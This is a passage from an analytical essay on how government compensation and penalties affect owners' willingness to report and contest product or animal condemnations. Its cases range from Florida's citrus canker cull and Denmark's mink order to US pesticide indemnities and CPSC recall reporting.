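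Making compensation conditional on reporting can give owners a reason to sue. CKOM reports that the agency accused the farm of failing to report and of ignoring quarantine, and issued two violation notices carrying C$20,000 in penalties. Such fines don't change the contest rule, because the owner owes them whether or not he sues over the cull, but cutting his compensation does. In the earlier example, an owner offered 80 would not sue, but if the government cut his payment to 40 for reporting late, he would gain 3 on average by suing.

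### Backyard trees in Florida

Citrus canker is a bacterial disease that blemishes fruit and makes it drop early but does not affect people. Inspectors found it near Miami airport in September 1995. Florida at first cut down infected trees and all other citrus within 125 feet, a distance based on Argentine research from the 1960s. The disease kept spreading, and a new study found that the bacteria fell within 1,900 feet of an infected tree 95 per cent of the time, according to the Florida Senate's *Interim Mandatory Review, Citrus Canker Exposed Trees* (2004). The state adopted the new radius, which increased the area condemned around each diseased tree from about one acre to about 260.

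Homeowners got a US$100 Walmart gift card for the first tree and $55 in cash for each additional tree, WUSF (2017) reported. The programme destroyed more than 16 million trees, including 865,000 in people's gardens.

Homeowners and local governments first challenged the 1,900-foot radius for cutting trees. *Addressing the Shaky Legal Foundations of Florida's Fight Against Citrus Canker* (Kamprath, 2005) describes how a judge halted the cutting in 2000 and an appeal court overturned him because the plaintiffs had skipped an administrative hearing. The judge at that hearing then found the department's rules too vague. The legislature wrote the radius into law in 2002, but another trial judge struck the law down. The state finally won in the Supreme Court of Florida in *Haire v. Florida Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services* (2004).

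From then on, an owner whose tree stood within 1,900 feet of an infected one had almost no chance of saving it. He had ten days to ask a court to suspend the order, and he could argue only that there was no infected tree or that his own was farther away. But the Supreme Court had also treated the fixed payment as a minimum, so owners of healthy trees could sue for their full value after the state had cut them down. As a result, the dispute shifted from whether the state could cut down a tree to how much it owed the owner.

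The contest rule works well here. An owner of three trees got $210 from the state. If a jury would have valued each tree at $344, the owner stood to gain $822 by suing, which is hardly worth a lawyer's time. In Lee County, however, one class action covered 33,957 trees on 11,811 properties (Callies, 2020, *Citrus Legal Fight Dismissed After Payment*). A hypothetical legal bill of $1 million would come to about $85 a property. The jury awarded $13.625 million, or about $1,150 a property, so even a one-in-ten chance of winning would have justified the expense.

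The juries disagreed widely about what a tree was worth. The Lee County award works out to about $400 a tree. In Orange County the figure was $344, according to Schneider's *Owners to get $42 million for citrus trees Florida destroyed*. LexisNexis' *In Re: Citrus Canker Litigation* reports that a jury chose $210 in March 2011. The first verdict, in Broward County, gave owners only about $34 a tree beyond what they had already received. Some jurors told the Christian Science Monitor that this was a compromise (*Florida to pay $11.5 million for cutting citrus trees*).

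Much depended on whether a healthy tree near a diseased one had any value. WFSU's *Brian P. Patchen v. Florida Dept. of Agriculture* (2003) summarises a case in which two courts gave a couple nothing for six large trees, because nobody would have bought them once they were condemned. Inverse Condemnation (2010) explains that the appeal judges in the Broward case noted that such trees had kept producing fruit and shade, and reasoned that the state had cut them down to benefit the citrus industry. The Broward approach better predicts what owners will do, since people with a tree in the garden want the oranges and have no plans to sell it.

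Low payments proved expensive for the state. Fees and interest doubled the Orange County award to about $700 a tree, and the state paid more than $42 million there. An early offer of $344 a tree would have saved the lawyers' fees, but the total saving would have been less than half, because the interest partly made up for paying late. Owners also had to wait for legislators to appropriate the money. The governor vetoed more than $37 million of payments in 2017 and approved $52 million for two counties the next year, according to WUSF's *Thousands Of Florida Homeowners Will Be Paid For Lost Trees* (2018). The Lee County owners, who sued in 2003, received their money in 2020.

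Better payments might not have saved the programme. The Produce News' *Florida agencies continue resolute fight against canker disease* states that the early lawsuits delayed it for several years, and canker had more time to spread while the courts held up the cutting. But a series of hurricanes then carried the bacteria too widely to be eradicated, which might have happened even without the delay. Not all the plaintiffs wanted money. Police arrested one man for obstructing the tree-cutters and pepper-sprayed others. Kamprath adds that some owners claimed compensation as another way to stop the cutting, hoping that the total would be more than the state could afford.

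### An unlawful order in Denmark

On 4 November 2020, Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, announced that farmers must kill all the country's mink because a mutated coronavirus in the animals might make future vaccines less effective. This was the widest of the four triggers, but the government had no legal power to apply it to healthy herds outside the infected zones.

Weeks before Danish ministers agreed on the mink cull, officials had noted that killing every herd would require a change in the law. Folketinget's *Beretning om Minkkommissionens beretning* (2022), the Danish parliament's report on the official inquiry, quotes this warning from an appendix to a file that the food minister, Mogens Jensen, approved on 22 September. Jensen told the inquiry that he did not remember receiving the appendix. A paper of 1 October, which the inquiry concluded he had read, raised the point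 again. On 3 November, ministers agreed on the cull and on a speed bonus, an extra payment for farmers who killed their animals quickly. Jensen said that nobody at that meeting discussed the legal basis. Parliament passed the necessary law on 21 December.

A speed bonus discourages owners from contesting an order, whereas suspending the order encourages them, because an owner who waits for a judge loses the bonus. Suppose a farmer values his herd at 100 and the government offers him 95, plus a bonus of 5 if he accepts quickly. If he contests and wins, he gets 5 more than the base offer, so a 90 per cent chance of winning is worth 4.5 to him. Contesting would also lose him the bonus of 5 and add 3 in legal costs, a total of 8, so he does better to accept the offer.

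Compensation for the Danish cull was large, and farmers killed several million mink, so the case fits the rule. But it is weak evidence, because the farmers didn't know they had a winning argument. The Local's *Danish PM 'grossly misled' during 2020 mink announcement* (2022) reports that the inquiry found Frederiksen had "grossly misled" people at the press conference. Police also contacted farmers outside the infected zones. A farmer who believes an order is lawful will think he has almost no chance of winning, whatever a court would have decided.

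Most of the argument took place in parliament. In Folketinget's *Spørgsmål nr. 69 til L 77*, a member asked on 18 November why the government had not withdrawn the order once it knew there was no legal basis for it. By then, an answer was of little use to owners who had already killed their breeding stock. Generous payments for acting quickly suit a real emergency, but they also give owners less reason to contest an order, and owners are the people most likely to discover that it is unlawful.

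### Geronimo

Helen Macdonald, an alpaca breeder and veterinary nurse in Gloucestershire, imported a stud called Geronimo from New Zealand in August 2017. Geronimo had passed two skin tests for bovine tuberculosis before leaving, according to Crimeline's *R (on the application of MacDonald) v Secretary of State for Environment*. He then failed two blood tests in England. Macdonald argued that the results were false positives because vets had first injected him with tuberculin, a substance that primes the immune system to react.

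Macdonald began her legal challenge in 2018. The next year, a judge refused to order another test because Parliament had entrusted such decisions to the minister, according to Francis Taylor Building's *High Court Rejects Claim Over Alpaca Bovine Tuberculosis Tests*. In May 2021, a district judge granted a warrant to remove and kill her alpaca, Geronimo. She appealed, but on 29 July the High Court upheld the warrant because the earlier findings bound her (*MacDonald v Animal Plant and Health Agency*). On 18 August, another judge saw "no prospect" of her reopening the case (Farmers Weekly, *High Court refuses final efforts to save Geronimo the alpaca*, 2021). Officials killed Geronimo on 31 August.

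Geronimo's case was a confirmed failure, which should be the trigger owners contest least, and perhaps it is. The authorities culled 205 alpacas, llamas and similar animals in 2020, according to FarmingUK's *Geronimo to be euthanised after last-ditch attempt to save animal*, and hardly any of them became famous. Guernsey Press' *Farmer loses High Court bid to save stud alpaca Geronimo* (2021) calls him "very valuable", so the first lawsuit might have made financial sense. The later ones are harder to explain that way. If Macdonald's chance of winning had fallen to one in a hundred by 2021, and a case still cost 3, he would have to be worth 300 more to her than the payment. But each case also kept him alive longer, which an attached owner would value in itself.

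### What a higher payment cannot settle

Florida's damages suits fit the contest rule best. The owners had already lost their trees, wanted money, and sued once they could share the cost of suing. Macdonald and the ostrich farmers fit it less well, because they wanted to keep their animals and believed that officials were wrong about them.

Suppose an owner would get an extra 50 from winning, because he is attached to the product or wants to prove his point. In the standard example, the payment needed to keep him out of court rises from 70 to 120, which is more than the product is worth. If an authority paid everyone 120, it would tempt owners to report sound products as faulty, and the payment would still be too low for an owner who values winning at 500. Nobody knows how many such owners there are, because law reports rarely include the owners who accept payment.

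### Retests, appeals and paying the loser

An independent retest that confirms the first result can persuade an owner who thought it was wrong. Suppose 200 animals have failed a test, and 20 of them are healthy. A second test clears 18 of those 20, but also 9 of the 180 infected ones. Only 2 of the 173 animals that fail again are healthy. If judges always ruled correctly, the owners of those 173 would have about a 1 per cent chance of winning and no financial reason to sue.

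The authority's problem is that a third of the 27 animals that passed are infected. The Canadian agency had a similar worry about the ostriches, which can spread the virus while looking healthy. It had considered selective killing in December 2022 at the request of poultry producers, but decided against it partly because Canada would lose export markets. A retest also needs different sources of error from the first test. If the tuberculin injection caused Geronimo's first positive result, repeating the procedure would probably cause a second.

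Retests should also encourage reporting. Suppose an owner sees an odd symptom in a healthy animal worth 100. If the official test has a 5 per cent chance of condemning the animal and the payment is 60, he loses 2 on average by reporting. A retest that corrects nine out of ten such mistakes reduces that loss to 0.2. As in the earlier extension of Fraser's model, reducing the owner's loss from a false alarm lowers the payment needed to get an early report.

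Faster appeals make delay less profitable. If a product earns 1 a month and an appeal costs 3, an owner who brings a one-month appeal just to gain time loses money. But speed helps little if no reviewer can consider the owner's real objection. The Canadian committee answered within ten days, but it applied the agency's own criteria, and the courts that heard the cases later could not reweigh the science. Florida's ten-day procedure covered only two questions of fact, so people with broader complaints went elsewhere. A standing panel of outside vets with the power to decide whether an animal is dangerous would work better in both cases, provided the animals stayed in isolation while it met.

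Fast appeals slightly reduce reporting. Under the slow system, an owner with a faulty product could report it, sue, and make 9 from the nine-month delay, less 3 in costs. A fast appeal removes that gain of 6, which for him is like an equal cut in the payment. The authority may have to raise the rate to make up for some of it.

Governments could discourage lawsuits by refusing to pay anyone who contests an order and loses. With a payment of 60, an owner would then need more than a 63 per cent chance of winning to make going to court worthwhile, up from 7.5 per cent. This would stop hopeless cases, but also cases where the owner has an even chance of being right. It would also make reporting riskier, because an owner with an even chance would lose the right to contest without giving up the payment, which is worth 17.

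Florida's courts treated the destruction of trees and compensation for them as separate questions. In July 2003, the Florida District Court of Appeal (2003) ruled against an Orlando couple who had no lawyer and lifted the suspension that had protected their trees, but left them free to claim compensation. They could be paid without agreeing that the trees were dangerous.

Making the loser pay some of the other side's costs is a gentler way to discourage weak cases. Suppose the loser must pay 5. An owner with a one-in-ten chance of winning now loses 3.5 on average by suing over a payment of 60, while one with an even chance still gains 14.5 on average. But the amount has to be large enough for owners to notice. CKOM reports that one ruling required the ostrich farm to pay C$7,000 in costs, about 0.6 per cent of the compensation on offer.

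## What happened when governments paid the makers of banned products?

The ostrich farm and Florida's homeowners lost property to diseases they had not created, whereas a manufacturer designs and tests its own product and may hold test results that nobody outside the company has seen. American pesticide companies argued for years that their studies were trade secrets, which the government could not show to outsiders. According to *1988 FIFRA Amendments* (Ferguson and Gray, 1989), the Supreme Court resolved those disputes only in 1984 and 1985.

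A maker can also gain more than a farmer by hiding a problem, because a company can sell a faulty product for years, while a farmer can sell a sick herd only once. Suppose a product earns its maker 10 a month, and the unsold stock cost 30 to make. If the government covers the cost of the stock, the company gets 30 for reporting a fault today. If it hides the fault for a year, it earns 120. If the government then bans the product, the company can also claim for the stock it still holds, unless the law excludes companies that knew about the fault.

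Makers can also spread a loss over many sales, which a farmer who loses his only herd cannot do. After the US banned cyclamate sweeteners in 1969, supporters of a compensation bill put the soft-drink companies' losses at $34 million. Americans had been drinking 600 to 800 million bottles of diet drinks a year, according to Washington Monthly's *Picking Up the Tab* (1972), so the loss came to about 4 to 6 cents a bottle if spread over one year's sales, or about half a cent over ten years' sales.

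Paying makers may therefore bring little gain in reporting, and it gives the regulator a bill for acting.

### The pesticide indemnity of 1972

The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) requires a pesticide to be registered with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before anyone may sell it. In October 1972, Congress added section 15, which promised to pay people who still held a pesticide when the EPA banned it. Congress rewrote the section in 1988, and the U.S. Code's *Indemnities* gives the current wording.

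Compensation is available only if EPA notifies the maker that it intends to suspend the product's registration, or that it has issued an emergency suspension, and the registration is then suspended and later cancelled. People who owned stock of the product just before the notice can claim what it cost them, up to its market value. The payment does not cover lost sales or idle factories.

A pesticide maker has some reason to wait for a suspension notice, because it may have a claim to compensation if the notice arrives but has none if it withdraws the product first. EPA uses suspension when a product seems too dangerous to leave on sale during a cancellation case. Cancelling a registration without suspending it first creates no claim, so an official short of money has a reason to take that slower route even when the danger is urgent.

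EPA can also save money by letting people use up their stock, because it subtracts whatever they use from the claim. If farmers hold $100 worth of a banned pesticide and spray $70 worth, the government pays for only the remaining $30 worth, but the rest ends up on the fields.

Section 15 denies compensation if EPA finds that the company had facts showing that the pesticide did not qualify for registration and kept producing it without giving timely notice of those facts. In the example above, this exception lowers the return on a year's silence from 150 to 120. Reporting still brings only 30, so the exception would not change the company's decision without a large fine as well.

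Despite the exception, a company that learned of a danger, stopped production and said nothing while it sold off its stock would apparently keep its claim for whatever was left. A company could also avoid the exception by not looking hard for dangers. Ferguson and Gray report that EPA discovered in 1976 that a major independent laboratory had committed widespread fraud in its toxicity studies. A maker that had relied on such a laboratory might honestly not know that its product was dangerous, and the indemnity gave it little reason to check.

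### The cost to the regulator

EPA's suspensions of the weedkillers 2,4,5-T, silvex and dinoseb and the fumigant EDB put the indemnity into practice and led to disputes over how the agency had acted. *EPA Procedures in Suspending Uses of Pesticides* (1980), a report by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, examines whether EPA had suspended most uses of two of these products fairly. Claims could also take a long time. Environmental Law Reporter's *Cedar Chem. Corp. v. United States* (1989) summarises a ruling on a company's claim for its dinoseb stocks, which EPA was required to process quickly under an agreement between the parties.

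Critics predicted from the start that such payments would discourage bans. The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental campaign group, warned in its *1972 Scorecard Vote* that the payments inhibited regulation and made it profitable to produce untested substances. Ferguson and Gray, writing after the 1988 reform, describe the old obligation to pay compensation as a potential threat to EPA's budget that "could thwart its efforts to protect the public". Their agreement carries some weight because Ferguson was general counsel of the pesticide makers' trade association and Gray was a lawyer at EPA.

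Suppose a ban would prevent harm worth 150 and make stock worth 100 unsaleable. The ban is worth ordering, but the agency would have to pay the makers 100 from its own budget. The benefit would go to people who never learn that they escaped an illness, so officials have a reason to delay the ban.

The lost stock is a real cost, and a regulator that bears none of it might order a ban that prevents harm worth only 50. Charging the agency for the stock corrects this only if the agency also receives credit for the harm it prevents, and agency budgets do not normally include such credit.

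Still, the threat to EPA's budget does not show that the agency delayed any particular ban. Comparing the number of suspensions before and after the 1988 reform would be a better test, but the result would be hard to interpret. The reform also sped up EPA's review of old pesticides, and was expected to raise more than $150 million in fees over nine years to pay for it. An increase in suspensions could therefore reflect either the faster review or the fact that EPA had less compensation to pay.

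Congress had also considered extending indemnities. The Toxic Substances Control Act required EPA to study whether, and on what terms, the government should compensate people for losses caused by the agency's actions. EPA delivered the study five years late. GAO's *Assessment of the Adequacy of the EPA Indemnification Study* (1984) found the study adequate for Congress to decide whether EPA needed new indemnity schemes. Four years later, Congress narrowed the pesticide scheme instead.

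### The reform of 1988

President Reagan signed the amendments, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 100-532* (1988), on 25 October 1988. They included a separate title on indemnities, and the new payment rules took effect 180 days later. Senator Patrick Leahy, who introduced the amendments, said they moved the cost of reimbursing manufacturers, and of storing and disposing of banned pesticides, from EPA and the taxpayer to the manufacturers.

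| Holder of the banned stock | Who pays under the 1988 rules | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Government | Congress must first appropriate money for that specific payment |
| Farmer or other end user | Government, from its standing fund for court judgments | The holder owned the stock for use, not for resale |
| Dealer or distributor | The seller who supplied it | The seller gave no written notice, at the time of sale, refusing reimbursement |
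| Dealer whose supplier is insolvent | Government, from the same fund | The supplier gave no such notice and cannot pay |

If a maker qualifies for payment, EPA must now report its reasons and the estimated cost to four congressional committees and ask for the money. This largely removes the threat to the agency's budget. Congress also moved claims under the old rules to the judgment fund, so the reform covered both past and future bans.

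A maker deciding whether to report a fault can no longer count on compensation. If it thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that Congress will appropriate 30 for its stock, the promise is worth 3. The reform protected the regulator but removed most of whatever incentive to report the indemnity had given makers. That was probably a small loss, since payment for stock had never matched the profit from continued sales.

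The reform also gave EPA its first power to order recalls of suspended or cancelled pesticides. The weedkiller DCPA shows how a maker's refunds can now reduce government payments. According to EPA, the maker, AMVAC, started collecting unused stock from distributors, retailers and users before the agency issued its final cancellation order on 23 October 2024. AMVAC reimbursed them for unopened containers, and EPA deducts that money from any indemnity it owes users.

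The records on section 15 mostly concern budgets and bans. The section's exception for makers who knew of a danger could have led some companies to report it earlier, but the evidence doesn't show that it did.

### Clean cranberries

Other payments began as improvised responses to a ban or a scare. In the cranberry scare of 1959, a pesticide contaminated fruit from a few bogs, and hundreds of growers with clean crops could not sell them either. According to Washington Monthly, the Department of Agriculture rescued the growers in the early 1960s by buying the surplus and feeding it to schoolchildren.

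Most of these growers had no fault to report and could not have prevented the contamination on someone else's land, so the rescue is not evidence of how payment affects reporting. Other industries would cite it as a precedent, though it was not a very close one. In a House debate recorded in Congressional Record (1972), Congressman Rogers pointed out that farm law already provided for restoring farmers' purchasing power in such cases. Makers of food additives had no equivalent law.

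### Cyclamates and the argument from approval

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved cyclamate in 1951 as a sweetener for people who had to avoid sugar. By the late 1960s, manufacturers were putting it in soft drinks, tinned fruit and children's vitamins. In October 1969, researchers at Abbott Laboratories, the largest producer, found that cyclamate caused bladder cancer in rats. Abbott gave the results to the FDA. The law required the agency to ban any additive shown to cause cancer in animals, and it announced the ban on 18 October.

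Abbott reported the decisive evidence against its sweetener, cyclamate, without being offered compensation, although the product had brought in about $13 million in sales the previous year. This is one of the few clear acts of reporting in these cases, and it suggests that payment is sometimes unnecessary. It is hard to conclude more, because the company may have expected the truth to come out anyway. FDA researchers had already found chromosome damage, and birth defects in chicks. When the final results arrived, Abbott was still defending cyclamate at a seminar it was sponsoring for the food industry.

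The campaign for compensation came afterwards. A bill drafted by the National Canners Association reached the Senate in 1970 but made no progress. Robert Finch, the health secretary, estimated that it would cost $250–500 million and called such a ban "a normal hazard of doing business". A second version was introduced in the House in 1971, with an estimated cost of $100–120 million. Sceptics thought companies were keeping the figure low until the bill passed. Rogers told the House that the FDA's entire budget for fiscal year 1972 was a little over $118 million.

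The bill would have let growers, manufacturers, packers and distributors sue the government for their direct and indirect costs, but not for lost profits. They would have had to show that they had relied in good faith on the FDA's list of additives "generally recognized as safe", which had included cyclamate.

Fruit growers had the most sympathetic claim. California Canners and Growers, a cooperative of 1,145 farmers, had just finished packing the year's harvest with the sweetener cyclamate when the government banned it. Estimates of the cooperative's loss ran up to $15 million, or about $13,000 a farmer. More than half the members delivered less than $12,500 worth of produce in a season. The growers hadn't designed the sweetener or tested it, and they could not easily recover their losses from Abbott, whose contracts excluded liability.

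Supporters argued that the list amounted to a government assurance. One compared a company that relied on it to someone who buys a financial instrument in good faith. Because the product was listed, the court would presume that the company had acted in good faith, and the government would have to prove that the company knew the assurance was wrong.

Opponents replied that the list only exempted substances from testing. To compile it, the FDA had written to 900 scientists, and 355 had answered. Warnings about cyclamate had also continued for years. Coca-Cola and Pepsi had developed replacement drinks a year before the ban, and when rumours spread in early 1969 that the FDA would remove cyclamate from the list, food and drink companies sent the agency stacks of letters and telegrams urging delay. The companies could hardly claim to have relied on the government's decision when they were pressing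 for it themselves.

Approval is also weaker support for a maker's claim because regulators commonly base it on data the maker supplies, so a maker that relies on the approval is partly relying on its own tests. A peach grower who reads the list has no such data and can much more credibly say that the government misled him. The 1988 pesticide reform made a similar distinction, keeping a firm entitlement to compensation for users but leaving makers dependent on Congress.

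Another argument concerned government mistakes. In 1964 the FDA wrongly found that spinach grown by the Mizokami brothers was contaminated, and the government repaid their losses. Rogers accepted that precedent but saw no error in the cyclamate ban. Robert Leggett, who supported compensation, countered that a House committee had faulted the FDA for failing for several years to protect the public from cyclamate. But that failure mainly hurt the people who consumed cyclamate, while the companies gained extra years of sales.

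The House passed the bill on 24 July 1972 by 177 votes to 170, after six members switched sides at the last moment. It then stalled in a Senate committee and never became law.

No company could have counted on payment before 1969, so the bill doesn't show how compensation affects reporting. There is some evidence about prevention. Campbell, the soup company, had considered cyclamate too risky to use, and a Coca-Cola representative called its replacement drinks a form of insurance. The prospect of an uncompensated loss presumably encouraged this caution. Washington Monthly argued that paying the other companies would have made Campbell's decision look foolish, and that companies with no reason to police themselves would have made thousands more bans necessary. The second claim is speculation, but the first follows because the bill tied payment to the size of the loss.

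### Tris in children's nightclothes

Clothing companies used Tris, a flame retardant, to meet the strict flammability rules that the government introduced for children's sleepwear in 1971 and 1974. After information emerged in 1975 that Tris might cause cancer, some firms stopped using it and others carried on. The Consumer Product Safety Commission banned sleepwear containing it on 8 April 1977, and Congress then passed a bill allowing firms to sue the government for their losses.

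These companies had a stronger reliance argument than the cyclamate makers because the government had required them to make fire-resistant garments. But it had not required them to keep using Tris, and the firms that stopped after 1975 showed that there was a choice.

President Jimmy Carter refused to sign the bill on 8 November 1978. In his memorandum, printed in Congressional Record (1978), he said that the fire rules and the ban were both justified and that producers and retailers were responsible for the safety of what they sold. He feared that the government would have to pay industry whenever new information showed that a product used to meet a standard was hazardous. The bill might also have paid firms that kept selling Tris after they knew, or should have known, of the danger, without accounting for their earlier earnings from it. He called this use of public money "unprecedented",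 although Congress had promised something similar to pesticide makers six years earlier.

U.S. Senate records list the president's refusal to sign the bill as an unchallenged pocket veto, meaning that the bill died because Congress had adjourned. Congress later passed a law allowing claims for the Tris losses.

The prevention condition can be applied to Carter's point about firms that knew. Suppose a firm in 1975 sees an even chance of a ban on Tris. A ban would cost it 40 in unsold stock, and switching to another method now would cost 15. Without compensation, continuing to use Tris costs it 20 on average, so it switches. If it expects the government to pay half the value of the stock, continuing costs only 10 on average, so it keeps using Tris. A firm that switched promptly would have no banned stock in 1977 and nothing to claim.

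This is a reason to worry about paying for later bans, but it can't explain what the Tris firms did in 1975, when they had no promise of payment. Firms responded differently to the same warning, but the history doesn't show that compensation, or its absence, led to the disclosure of any hidden test result.

### The beekeepers

The beekeeper programme is a closer test of moral hazard, because beekeepers knew about the payments when deciding where to keep their hives. The Agricultural Act of 1970 authorised payments to beekeepers who, through no fault of their own, lost bees to federally approved pesticides, including losses as far back as January 1967. The argument that the government should pay because it had approved the product was strongest here, since beekeepers had not made the pesticides and, in most cases, had not sprayed them.

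GAO reviewed the programme in five states and reported in 1973. By 24 January of that year, the government had paid about $6.6 million.

| Year of the bee losses | Paid by January 1973 |
|---|---|
| 1967 | $892,000 |
| 1968 | $878,000 |
| 1969 | $896,000 |
| 1970 | $962,000 |
| 1971 | $2,739,000 |

Nearly all the losses in the first four years happened before the programme existed, so those years are useful for comparison. Payments for 1971, the first full year in which beekeepers could expect compensation, were almost three times those for 1970, even though the number of colonies in the country fell by about 5 per cent. One would expect such a rise if beekeepers had become careless.

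However, beekeepers also had trouble proving old losses, and $5.2 million of claims for 1967–71 remained unpaid, mostly for lack of evidence. If all of those claims had been for the first four years and had been paid in full, the average annual payment for those years would have been about $2.2 million. That is still below the 1971 figure, but some beekeepers had probably never claimed for older losses. Heavier spraying in 1971 could also explain part of the rise. The payments are consistent with moral hazard but do not prove that it occurred, and GAO did not measure how much care beekeepers took.

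Until June 1972, the government paid beekeepers $20 for each destroyed colony, more than the $14.50 GAO estimated it cost to replace one. Some beekeepers could replace their losses without spending cash by splitting healthy colonies, though they then got less honey. The Department of Agriculture cut the rate to $15 after its auditors questioned the payments. Officials and beekeepers' representatives thought the new rates would keep a beekeeper in business if he took reasonable care.

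The programme could also have made farmers less careful when spraying, because it deducted anything a beekeeper won in court from his payment. If he had lost 100 and the programme paid 70, winning the full 100 from the farmer would leave him only 30 better off, before legal costs. Beekeepers would then have less reason to sue, and farmers less reason to avoid harming bees, although GAO did not test this either.

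GAO's findings on reporting are more direct. Insect specialists said that an inspector needed to see dead bees within 14 days to judge the cause accurately. In one Texas county, inspections for seven claims in 1971 took place an average of 81 days after the loss because the beekeepers reported late; inspectors came within a week of hearing about each one. Beekeepers had until 1 April of the following year to file a claim, and the rules set no deadline for reporting the loss, so payment did little to encourage prompt reporting. GAO recommended time limits, and the department agreed to introduce them. Seven claims are very few, but the delay is what one would expect when beekeepers receive the same payment whether they report early or late.

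The programme also needed information from people it did not pay. To prove a claim in Louisiana and Texas, a beekeeper had to get nearby farmers to say they had used an approved pesticide. Farmers were often unwilling because they feared the beekeeper would sue them or the government would ban the product. Paying the beekeeper more would not have removed either fear. Officials in Arkansas had less difficulty because farmers there generally added a denial of liability to their statements.

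## How do product recalls get failures reported without public compensation?

When a toaster catches fire because of a design fault, its manufacturer normally has to report the fault, pay for the recall and compensate anyone injured. The same is true of most consumer goods, and the government doesn't normally pay firms to report. Because reporting costs money, a firm has a financial reason to do it only if it expects staying silent to cost more.

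Makers of consumer products often report failures without public compensation because the failures tend to come to light anyway. A farmer can sell a sick cow before anyone notices, but customers whose toasters keep failing complain to shops, regulators and lawyers.

### The duty to report

In the US, section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act applies to manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers. As In Compliance Magazine's *CPSC Gets Aggressive About Failure to Report* explains, they must immediately notify the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) if they have information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product:

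- fails to comply with a voluntary standard on which the CPSC has relied;
- fails to meet a mandatory safety standard or breaches a ban;
- contains a defect that could create a substantial hazard; or
- creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death.

The firm has 24 hours to report after obtaining the information, and CPSC staff advise, "when in doubt, report". This advice asks firms to report the first sign of a possible problem, even though it may turn out to be nothing.

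The maximum civil penalty is $120,000 for each violation and $17.15 million for a related series, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026). Whether that is enough depends on how likely the fault is to come to light. Let R be the cost of a recall today, R′ the cost of a later one, S the profit from staying silent in the meantime, e the chance of exposure and F the fine. Reporting pays if:

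e(R′ + F) > S + R

Suppose a recall costs $10 million today or $12 million in a year, and the company earns $5 million by staying silent for that year. If the chance of exposure is 80 per cent, any fine above $6.75 million makes reporting the better choice. At 50 per cent, the fine would have to exceed $18 million, which is over the cap. For a company with dollar amounts ten times as large but the same cap, the maximum fine would be too small to make reporting the better choice even if exposure were certain. These figures are invented and leave out lawsuits and prison.

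A firm can wait years to report a dangerous product. In March 2026, the bicycle parts maker Shimano agreed to pay $11.5 million for failing to report cranksets that could come apart while someone was riding. Henry, O'Donnell and Gopal (2026), in *The Importance of Timely Product Safety Reporting*, report that, according to the CPSC, the company received thousands of warranty claims between 2013 and 2022, and dozens of complaints from people with serious injuries, including broken bones. It made nine design and manufacturing changes to the cranksets in that time. Spread over those years, the penalty is little more than $1 million a year.

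### The Gree dehumidifiers

The best-known case of late reporting led to the prosecution of two executives at Gree USA, which sold dehumidifiers made by its Chinese parent company. Federal prosecutors said the two received several reports in September 2012 that the machines were defective and could catch fire. CBS News' *LA County executives sentenced for faulty dehumidifiers* reports that the company kept selling the machines for at least six months before telling the CPSC, and links them to more than 450 fires.

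Gree USA pleaded guilty to failing to notify the CPSC and received a $500,000 criminal fine. The fine was part of a $91 million resolution with three Gree companies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Gree Subsidiary Sentenced for Failure to Report Dangerous Dehumidifiers*. The total was more than five times the current cap on civil penalties, so a criminal case can cost a large firm far more than a civil penalty.

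The executives were Charley Loh, the chief executive, and Simon Chu, the chief administrative officer. Both were also part owners, according to Retail & Consumer Products Law's *Corporate Executives Are Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report* (2025). In November 2023, a jury convicted both of conspiracy to defraud the CPSC and of failing to provide the required information, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. In June 2025, a judge sentenced Loh to 40 months in prison and a $12,000 fine, and Chu to 38 months and a $5,000 fine. Cooley's *First-Ever Sentencing of Corporate Executives for Failure to Report* (2025) reports that both have appealed.

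The fines are trivial next to the revenue from millions of dehumidifiers. Unlike with a fine, an executive can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders or insure against it, and prison is just as unpleasant for an executive at a large company as at a small one. However, almost 13 years passed between the first reports and the sentences, and nobody had faced this kind of criminal prosecution before, so an executive in 2012 could reasonably have thought the risk of prison was close to zero.

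### Quick recalls without a finding of hazard

Penalties discourage firms from staying silent, but an agency can also make reporting easier without paying anyone. The CPSC started its Fast Track programme as a pilot in August 1995 and made it permanent in March 1997. A firm that joins must stop selling the product immediately and be ready within 20 working days to start a recall that offers users a refund, repair or replacement. CPSC's *Fast Track Questions* also lists a joint news release, shop posters, a notice on the firm's home page and letters to distributors.

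In return, CPSC staff do not make a preliminary determination that the product contains a defect that creates a substantial hazard. Some firms fear that such a finding would help people sue them, according to CPSC Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Fast Track Recall Program* (2017). Suppose a firm faces claims of $20 million, and a finding would raise its chance of losing from 30 to 50 per cent. Avoiding the finding is then worth $4 million to the firm. Taxpayers pay nothing for this inducement, but it disadvantages injured customers, who lose a piece of evidence.

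The programme also saves time. Staff assess a Fast Track product within seven working days, compared with up to 40 for an ordinary case. A preliminary determination can take up to six months. In the pilot, firms took an average of 14 working days to start corrective action.

About a third of recall cases went through Fast Track during the pilot, and the share was similar in fiscal years 2014 to 2016. U.S. PIRG Education Fund's *Safe at Home* (2024) put the share at more than half of recalls, though the figures may have been calculated differently.

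| Fiscal year | Fast Track cases | Share meeting the 20-day target |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 207 | 95.7% |
| 2015 | 249 | 95.6% |
| 2016 | 259 | 96.9% |

These success rates, which the CPSC Office of Inspector General calculated, are less impressive than they look. The CPSC counts the days from when it opens a case to when the firm stops selling the product, which may be long before customers get their money back. In about 80 per cent of cases, the firm had stopped selling before the case opened, and the CPSC counts that as zero days. If the 80 per cent applies to 2016, about 85 per cent of the remaining firms met the target that year.

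More importantly, the measure does not show how long firms had known about the fault. In six of the 2016 cases, the firm had stopped selling the product at least a year before the case opened, and in two of those it had stopped in fiscal year 2011. Some may have stopped for ordinary commercial reasons, but any firm that stopped because it knew of a danger left the product in people's homes for at least a year.

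Fast Track therefore rewards companies for recalling a product quickly after reporting it, but not for reporting it quickly. A company that leaves complaints unreported for three years can still recall its product within 20 days of telling the CPSC. The auditors judged the programme effective at getting unsafe products off the market. Most of the companies they surveyed agreed, though the survey covered only companies that had chosen to use the programme.

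### Stricter enforcement by a smaller agency

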